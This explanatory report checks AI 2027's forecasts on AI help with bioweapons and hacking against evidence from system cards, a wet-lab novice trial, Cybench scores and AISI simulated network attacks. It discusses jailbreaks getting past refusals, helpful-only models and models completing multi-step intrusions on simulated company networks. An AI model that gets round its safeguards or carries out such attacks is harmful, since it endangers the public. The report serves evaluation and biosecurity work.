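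The average score on the abrin quiz was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, the average was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. Each group had between 33 and 48 people.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a gain of 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Judging from the published margins of error, that would be about 14 points for abrin and 16 for anthrax. The results make gains that large unlikely but don't rule out smaller ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference are about −3 to +15 points for abrin and −13 to +11 for anthrax.

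The contractors used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, so they may have shown no clear gain because the safeguards worked, because the agent had little to offer, or because an hour was too short. Anthropic's planning trial, which did show a clear gain, allowed up to two days and used a model without safeguards. OpenAI's system card contains no comparable trial of novices working with the helpful-only version, which would have provided the most direct evidence on whether the agent had reached High.

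### Why the rating changed when the scores didn't

OpenAI says its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High, the agent was somewhat better, and a series of seemingly minor improvements can take a model over the threshold. This is consistent with the definition of High, under which a new model is compared with the tools of 2021 and so doesn't have to be much better than the last one.

This explains a gradual approach to the threshold, but gives no particular reason to place it between o3 and ChatGPT agent. SecureBio's findings about searching explain that placement better, and also explain why scores on the written tests barely changed. OpenAI mostly wants those tests to measure reasoning, so it treats an answer found online as a kind of cheating and, where this matters, shows only the scores of models without browsing. But an answer the model looked up is just as useful to someone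 planning an attack.

AI 2027 had also described Agent-1 as useful to terrorists because it combined knowledge with browsing. The match is imperfect, since o3 could already browse and OpenAI had still rated it below High. But ChatGPT agent searched more persistently than o3 and combined more sources. Its other new ability, operating software, seems to have contributed little, given that it couldn't operate the design program and the seven experts rated it much lower on such tasks.

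### GPT-5 and the models after it

The explanation about searching doesn't apply to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's reasoning model, as High, again without definitive evidence. It says that the model "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that OpenAI chose the rating mainly to be ready for later, more capable updates.

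SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on the same four sets of questions, ten times each. It compared them with human experts, who answered questions matched to their own specialities.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | |

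The newer model scored lower on three of the four. On a long-form test of designing plasmids (small rings of DNA) for virology, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830. o3 still had the highest score on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test. OpenAI also added a harder test, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and weren't available online. gpt-5-thinking scored highest on it, one percentage point above o3.

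If gpt-5-thinking was close enough to the threshold to need High safeguards, it is hard to see why o3 wasn't. OpenAI gives a reason for its caution about GPT-5 but none for its earlier confidence in o3, released in April. Either o3 deserved the same rating, or the rating depended as much on the company's preparations as on what the model could do. In June, OpenAI had already put early versions of the new safeguards on o3.

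Helpful-only versions are supposed to show a model's full ability, but the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9% on the human pathogen test, about 11 points lower than the ordinary version. o3 showed a similar gap. Removing a model's refusals may make it less capable. If so, tests on helpful-only versions understate what a person could get from the ordinary model with a good jailbreak.

Outsiders would have struggled to settle the question about o3 from OpenAI's reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked several companies' reports against a list of what readers need to know about each test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for the long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 did no better than 11 of 23 on any test. Ho and Berg found that about half of OpenAI's biological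 evaluations were automatically marked question sets, which models quickly master and whose relevance to real danger is uncertain.

OpenAI intended the High rating to apply to later models too. At the launch of ChatGPT agent, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that safeguards had become an operational requirement for it and for more capable future models. Her statement appears in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT Agent Is Standing By*.

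The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* keeps four of the five written biology tests used for GPT-5, including the virology questions on which all the models had already beaten the typical expert. Such a test can still show which model is better, but not when a model becomes dangerous.

Refusals now also complicate the outside tests. In August 2025, SecureBio saw few or no refusals on its question sets. When it later compared a new pre-release model with existing ones, it noted that GPT-5.4 and an Anthropic model refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on human pathogens and molecular biology, and scored higher than the new model on those they answered. The refusals are reassuring about the safeguards, but they make the models' ability harder to measure, because the questions a model declines may well be the ones that matter most.

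OpenAI has also begun to deliberately improve its models' abilities in biology. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for research in biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. A model built for biologists is meant to have much of the knowledge relevant to bioweapons, whereas Agent-1 in AI 2027 picked up its knowledge of weapons as a by-product of training for other things.

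### Caution, or a new argument for safety

Teran, of the nuclear and biological security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for rating the agent High in July before it had definitive evidence. She recommended that other developers do the same, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Mowshowitz agreed that a company should use safeguards when it might need them. He added that people could dismiss Anthropic's precautions as paranoia or salesmanship, but couldn't plausibly say the same of OpenAI's.

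The rating also changed OpenAI's case for releasing its models. In its April framework, OpenAI had written that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. It thought its most advanced models couldn't pose severe biological risks even without safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, it argued instead that its safeguards, which include filters and account bans, reduced the risk enough to release the agent.

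A jailbreak matters far more under the second argument, because getting past a model's refusals gains an attacker nothing if the model can't help with a weapon. When a model might be able to help, its safeguards have to hold, and Heidecke told Axios that detecting misuse would require near perfection. OpenAI accepted a remaining risk that someone would find a universal jailbreak, partly because it expected a real attacker to need the model for weeks or months and hoped to catch them in that time. Teran approved of the approach but listed resistance to jailbreaks and the speed of detection among the open questions.

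The change in OpenAI's argument is more informative for judging AI 2027 than the High label. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to say that its product was harmless, and it had stopped saying so. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, went further. Nolan reported him as saying that models no longer provided only what people could find by searching, and that an agent without safeguards could offer advice closer to an expert's. The seven experts' ratings support his claim about the advice, but OpenAI had little evidence on whether a novice could act on it.

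### Three definitions of dangerous help

AI 2027's standard, "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons", is the least demanding of the three. The terrorists may already be skilled, and the model only has to help with design. A model that saved a trained microbiologist weeks of reading would arguably meet this standard.

Both companies' thresholds require the model to help people with only a basic technical background, and both cover more than design. Anthropic's CBRN-3 covers more steps than OpenAI's High, since it includes deploying the weapon. But High requires a stronger result, because the help must *enable* novices to create the threat. A model that improved a beginner's chances at every step but still left them unable to produce anything might meet Anthropic's wording, but it wouldn't meet OpenAI's. On that reading, High is the most demanding of the three, even though its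 2021 baseline makes it a little easier to reach than a baseline of today's tools would.

OpenAI's summary of the threshold in its system cards is stricter still, since it refers to a novice creating "severe biological harm" and not just a known threat. The specialists OpenAI consulted also identified a second danger, that the model would help experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats, and the company took measures against that too. The definition of High omits this danger, but AI 2027's wording covers it, since some terrorists are experts.

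The seven experts saw large time savings for people who already had laboratory experience, which is fairly good evidence for AI 2027's claim about design, several months before the date it gave. But they thought undergraduates would still lack the practical skills to use the agent's advice, which is a reason to doubt that the agent had reached High.

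## Whether AI help lets novices do laboratory biology

The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI expected undergraduates to lack the practical skills to use its advice. In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts tested that idea on 153 novices in a real laboratory. It gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Four people in the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

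*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase how often novices completed complex laboratory work. This surprised many specialists, because the same models were beating virologists on written tests. The usual explanation, that laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't supply, is probably partly right, but it doesn't fit the results for the individual tasks very well.

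### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned them to the two groups. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, from late June to late August.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended.

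The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was harmless, and the tasks used unrelated materials, so their products weren't dangerous, even together.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began.

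This design is much stronger than that of Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4, which had groups of 8 to 10 and ended with a written plan. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

### Results by task

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates as percentages. The table converts them into numbers of people and adds the ratio of the two groups' rates, where 1 means no difference.

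| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

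The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 11 more people succeeded with AI and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (80% with AI, 63% without). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without adjusting for the number, and leaving out people who dropped out undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

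The AI group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. With more than eight weeks, some people in the AI group who fell short might have finished, so a patient attacker could have gained more from AI than the task completion figures suggest.

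### Why four against five leaves so much open

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group (roughly 14 people) and 40% of the AI group (roughly 31) would complete the core sequence. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Instead, nearly everyone failed, so the result depended on a handful of people. Three more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead by seven to five, a lead too small to show whether the AI or luck was responsible. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 to pass the trial's significance test, a success rate more than two and a half times the internet group's.

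The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the sequence, nine or ten people in 77 would be expected to succeed instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have detected a difference of that size only 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

They later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that estimates how probable different effect sizes are. The model accounts for differences between tasks and in participants' ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI would lower the success rate by about a quarter. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little.

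For the core sequence, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.32 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. This would mean about seven completions among 77 people with AI, though anything from three or four to 12 is plausible. These figures are somewhat tentative because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it relies partly on the easier tasks to estimate the effect on the harder ones.

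So the trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. The evidence against a large effect is still informative, because many people had expected one. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 people in the AI group, but only four completed them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group.

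The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change theirs. A small revision seems right, because the trial didn't rule out a moderate effect.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The written-test result that contrasts most sharply with the trial comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. The test has 322 questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio gave about three dozen leading experts the parts that matched their fields, and they averaged 22%.

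Specialists score this low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person answering must pick out all the true ones and no others. A virologist who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right only 22% of the time. The questions with images don't explain the low average, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score on the text-only questions as 21.1%.

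OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% when they take the test alone.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could make use of this ability. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, all at a computer, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI, about what random guessing would earn on the shortest questions. With AI they scored 27.7%, slightly above the experts.

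Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor closer to 3.5. Only ten people took the multiple-choice and short-answer tests, though each answered many questions, and some participants had experience evaluating language models.

Both studies came out in February 2026 and gave novices the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. With AI, novices scored five times as high on the virology test, but AI made no clear difference to whether novices could complete the laboratory work. Because the models were much the same, most of the difference in results must come from what the two kinds of task demand.

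### Tacit knowledge and wrong answers

Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but would struggle to explain how. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge includes knowing whether cells look healthy and how to handle them without contaminating them. A written test can cover these skills, but it can't establish whether someone has them.

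Those who think written tests exaggerate the danger argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a weapon, because someone still has to do the physical work and get materials and equipment. The trial gives this argument some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video can show movements instead of just describing them. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would need to do.

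But the results suggest that a lack of manual skill was not the main thing holding the AI group back. If it had been, AI should have helped least with the most hands-on tasks. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where AI most clearly seemed to help. Assembling DNA depends more on information, because participants had to choose the right fragments and materials, but the AI group did slightly worse at it.

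The models had often given wrong advice on that task. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to submit a correct one. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reports on an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The analysis found that incorrect advice was frequent, and the paper concludes that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

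The troubleshooting test on which models outscored virologists is much easier for a model than helping a student, which may explain why the models misled students so often. An expert has written each question, picked out the relevant facts, used the correct terms and supplied a list of possible answers. A novice at the bench first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough for the model to help. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models had no images of their work.

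The novice then has to judge the reply. A virologist will often recognise a bad suggestion and ask again, but a student may lose a week to it. Small errors also accumulate over a long procedure. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time, which would be an outstanding score on a written test, ten decisions in a row will all be right only about 35% of the time.

Hong and colleagues also found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded in growing cells, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use. Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem on written tasks, where the models working alone often beat the novices using them.

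In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the scientific paper that contained the key method. The advantage of AI disappeared, with scores of 58% without it and 53% with it. Perhaps much of the models' value to novices on written tasks comes from finding the right information, so people who already have it gain less. The task had flaws, though, since participants didn't get part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

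### What newer models might change

It matters a good deal whether the novices lacked skill or the models gave bad advice, because a better model can fix only the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones, and they show that advice became more accurate over that period. This is the best reason to think the trial understates how much current models could help a novice. It still isn't evidence that more novices would finish, because they would still have to do the manual work.

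Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, reports in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. He recommends running similar trials every six months to check what the quicker written tests seem to show.

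Righetti also gives reasons why any trial like this might underestimate the danger. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other developers can take months to build tools that make it more useful. He still thinks the result shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected little change. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had been too optimistic about what novices could do with AI, so they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

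*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested newer AI agents on 20 tasks built from the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at a certain point and had to decide what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The study is a company's preprint with one attempt at each task and no novices, but these systems are more than a year newer than most of those in the trial.

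OpenAI has begun to test similar skills. In November 2026, its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. Much like the sceptics of written tests, OpenAI argues that tests built from published figures may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. It reports that successive models have improved but still fall short in some areas.

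### Attackers with training

The trial's participants were novices, but AI 2027 warned of help to "terrorists", some of whom may have scientific training. It isn't obvious which group would gain more. A trained person already knows much of what a model could offer. But the novices in the trial struggled to ask the right questions and to spot wrong answers, and training helps with both.

LabBench gives some reason to think that the user's training would matter. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint could show that an agent had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent also expected it to save graduate students and researchers days of work.

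All of this concerns work on paper or at a computer. In Anthropic's planning trials, biologists with doctorates also produced better plans with AI, but no published trial has measured how AI affects trained people's work in a laboratory. Righetti considers such studies essential and much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success with an established method, and the work needs closer oversight because of what the participants might learn to do.

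AI 2027 warned only about designing a weapon, so the laboratory trial doesn't contradict it. The large gains on written tasks fit the warning better, but they support it only indirectly, because the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and tests whether people can fix experiments, not design weapons.

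## Hacking test scores against AI 2027's forecast

AI 2027's warning about hacking is easier to check than its warning about bioweapons, because the AI Futures Project attached numbers to it. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, predicted that the leading company's best model would score 80% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, by December 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% with fewer attempts than Dean had allowed.

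Dean also converted puzzle scores into an estimate of how well a model would hack in general, and that estimate is much less reliable. The best models of late 2025 still couldn't complete an attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. A model first did so in April 2026.

### The forecast and its conditions

To solve a Cybench puzzle, the solver has to find and exploit a weakness in a program, server or cipher to get a secret string, called a flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took its puzzles from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measured each puzzle's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

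The AI Futures Project's forecast covers the best model inside the leading company, whether or not the public could use it. The model gets at most ten attempts within a human-level cost limit, and is told after each attempt whether its answer was right.

| Leading company's best model | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
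| Top hackers it could replace for a day's work | under 1 | 1 | 3 |

A model has a *hacking horizon* of 50 minutes if it can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top professional team of five people 50 minutes.

The last row of the table is calculated from the horizon. Five people working for 50 minutes put in about four hours in total, or half of an eight-hour day, and Dean's table lists this as one hacker. But he defines replacing a hacker as completing 95% of the tasks, whereas the horizon requires only 50%, and his calculation doesn't adjust for the difference. The row therefore makes the forecast sound stronger than it is, because a model that fails half its tasks can't replace a professional.

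### From puzzle scores to a hacking horizon

Dean made two adjustments to get from puzzles to hacking in general. Puzzles have clear goals, but a real hacking team may have only a vague one, so he assumed that a model that solved nearly all puzzles of a given length would succeed at about half of all hacking tasks of that length. He then divided the length by five. The hardest Cybench puzzle took the fastest team about 25 hours, so a full score corresponds to a horizon of 5 hours.

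He chose five because competition puzzles are sure to have a solution, while a team attacking a real system might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one worked.

This seems to be a reason to multiply by five instead. Suppose each approach takes an hour and the fifth one works, so the real task takes five hours. Removing the four dead ends would turn it into a one-hour puzzle. By the same reasoning, a 25-hour puzzle corresponds to a 125-hour real task. Dividing makes sense only if dead ends slow a model much more than they slow people. They may well do so, but we can't infer how much more from the number of approaches a human team tries.

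Some discount is easier to justify, because the first solve time of 25 hours for the hardest puzzle may include time when the team slept or worked on other puzzles. Nobody has measured how much, so the 5-hour figure is a guess.

In a footnote to AI 2027's main story, Agent-1 scores 85% on Cybench and matches a top team on four-hour tasks, while the *Security Forecast* gives a horizon of 50 minutes at 80%. The footnote's time is nearly five times as long, so it may be the time for puzzles, or the total hours of the team's five members.

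The puzzles' solve times support Dean's intermediate figures better. Zhang and colleagues describe these times as spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by the same amount. If a model solved the puzzles in order of difficulty, one that scored 80% would reach puzzles with solve times of about 6.6 hours. Dividing by five gives 80 minutes, compared with Dean's 50. The same calculation for a score of 40% gives about 6 minutes, compared with his 10.

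The assumption about order was reasonable when he made it. In 2024, without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at puzzles solved faster than that succeeded.

The conversion is least informative at a score of 100%, because the last step up to that score depends on a single puzzle out of 40, and a model that solves all 40 may be far more capable than the test can measure.

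### What the models scored

Cybench scores are hard to compare without knowing how many attempts a model had at each puzzle and which puzzles the testers ran. Anthropic has published most of the high scores, and each time left out one to five puzzles because of practical problems running them.

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) and its system card for Opus 4.5. The scores on all 40 puzzles come from TakeoverBench, a website that reproduces the public Cybench leaderboard. The scores on 35 puzzles come from *Cybench*, an unofficial page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

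| Model | Release | Attempts per puzzle | Puzzles used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 10 | 37 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 | 40 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1 | 40 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10 | 37 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 | 39 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tested again | November 2025 | 1 | 35 | 89% |
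| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 | 35 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1 | 35 | 100% |

The Stack, a technology news site, cites a higher score for Opus 4 from Anthropic's system card, 22 of 39 puzzles (56%). It would explain the difference if Opus 4 had several attempts at each puzzle. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 20 points higher with ten attempts than with one.

Opus 4.5 met the 80% forecast a few weeks early. Its 82% is equivalent to 32 of the 39 puzzles, and even if it had failed the missing puzzle, its score would have been 32 of 40, exactly 80%. Allowing ten attempts could only have raised the score. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 to the public, whereas the forecast concerned the best model inside the company, which would be at least as good.

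Sonnet 4.5, the closest match to Dean's conditions, had fallen just short two months earlier. Counting the three missing puzzles as failures would lower its score from 76.5% to about 71%.

The cost condition is harder to check, but the models probably met it. On CyberGym, a separate test that uses known flaws in real open-source software, Anthropic paid about $45 to have Sonnet 4.5 try one task 30 times. An hour's work by a team of five professionals would cost far more.

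AI 2027's forecast of 100% by December 2026 may also have come true early. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports a score of 100% for Mythos Preview, but that score covers only 35 of the 40 puzzles. The other five may have been harder than average. When Anthropic went from 39 puzzles to 35, Opus 4.5's score rose from 82% to 89%, which would happen if it had failed most of the four that were dropped. A different test set-up could also explain the rise.

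In the worst case, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would score 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, which is still above the 85% that AI 2027 predicted for Agent-1 on its public release in early 2026. AI World also describes Opus 4.6's result as roughly 100% with 30 attempts per puzzle, while the unofficial notes list 100% with one attempt. Either way, Opus 4.6 had little room left to improve on Cybench.

Few other companies' scores are available for late 2025. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 39%, about what Dean thought the leading company's score had been a year earlier. OpenAI mostly reports results on its own set of puzzles. The forecast was about the leading company, so one model was enough to meet it, but not every new model had these abilities yet.

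Some of the increase may have come from memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues chose recent puzzles so that the answers were less likely to be in the training data of 2024 models. The training data of 2025 models could include more of the solutions that competitors had since posted online.

Contests against people suffer less from this problem because the puzzles are new. In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in PicoCTF, a high school competition with puzzles from beginner to expert level, and it came 297th out of 10,460 teams. So just before AI 2027 appeared, Claude was better than nearly all the students but far from winning.

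AI 2027 argued that hacking skill would come as a by-product of training models to code and browse. Anthropic says this was true of its earlier models. But for Sonnet 4.5, a small research team deliberately worked on improving the model's ability to find and fix software flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement was probably intentional.

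In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that many of Sonnet 4.5's security skills did not yet match those of professionals, and it did not treat the scores as proof of professional ability. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to complete one of Anthropic's network challenges without help. These challenges require a model to explore a network and exploit weaknesses on several machines, and Anthropic considers them the closest of its tests to real operations. Anthropic rated them easy or medium, meaning one person would need up to four hours.

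### The British institute's trend

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, measures something similar to AI 2027's hacking horizon. It estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

That doesn't mean Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AI 2027's 50 minutes, because the two horizons are different measures.

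| | AI 2027's hacking horizon | AISI's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate required | 50% | 80% |
| Human time | a top team of five | one expert |
| Tasks | hacking tasks in general | self-contained tasks, much like puzzles |
| Limit on the model | the cost of human labour | 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) |

AISI's stricter success rate and its limit on tokens shorten its horizon. Two other differences lengthen it, because one expert usually takes longer over a task than five people do, and a model will find puzzles easier than real systems. Nobody has worked out how to convert between the two measures.

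Their growth rates are easier to compare. Dean's horizon increases from 10 to 50 minutes during 2025, doubling about every 5.2 months, and then doubles about every 4.6 months in 2026. AISI estimated in November 2025 that its horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year, compared with Dean's fivefold growth in 2025. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year.

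AI 2027's growth rate would have looked much too fast in November and about right three months later. The estimate depends on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its longest task takes a person only 12 hours and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time within the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

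### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI also built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must take data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the test's results, the attack's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and each step helps make the next one possible. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

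This test is harder than a set of separate puzzles. A model that has a 95% chance of completing each step but can't recover from a mistake would complete all 32 less than one time in five. In practice models can try again, which is partly why their results keep improving as AISI raises their token limit, up to the 100 million allowed here.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test's attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16 steps and no complete attack. AISI also tested Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, all released in the second half of 2025, and none finished.

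A few weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

A full Cybench score doesn't establish that a model can complete the network attack. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the same 35 puzzles, but only Mythos Preview could complete the attack.

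They also give a rough check on the 5-hour horizon that Dean assigned to a full score. Five people working for five hours put in 25 hours, so a model with that horizon should complete a 20-hour attack about half the time. Opus 4.6 never did, which suggests that Dean's conversion was too generous, even after dividing by five. The newer Mythos Preview completed it 60% of the time, so by the spring a model had reached roughly the level forecast for December 2026 on this one test. But five people can't always split a sequence of steps evenly, and AISI didn't set the cost limit that AI 2027 requires.

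The forecast for December 2025 was a horizon of 50 minutes, or about four hours of combined work. A model at that level wouldn't be expected to complete a 20-hour attack, so the failures of Opus 4.5 and the other late-2025 models don't contradict AI 2027. But the failures do limit how much skill "a good hacker" can be taken to imply at that date.

AISI's networks are also easier targets than many real ones. They have no staff watching for intruders and lack many common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. By then, a real group had used Claude for espionage, but with people directing it.

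### Harder tests in 2026

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, including several that models hadn't yet mastered. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

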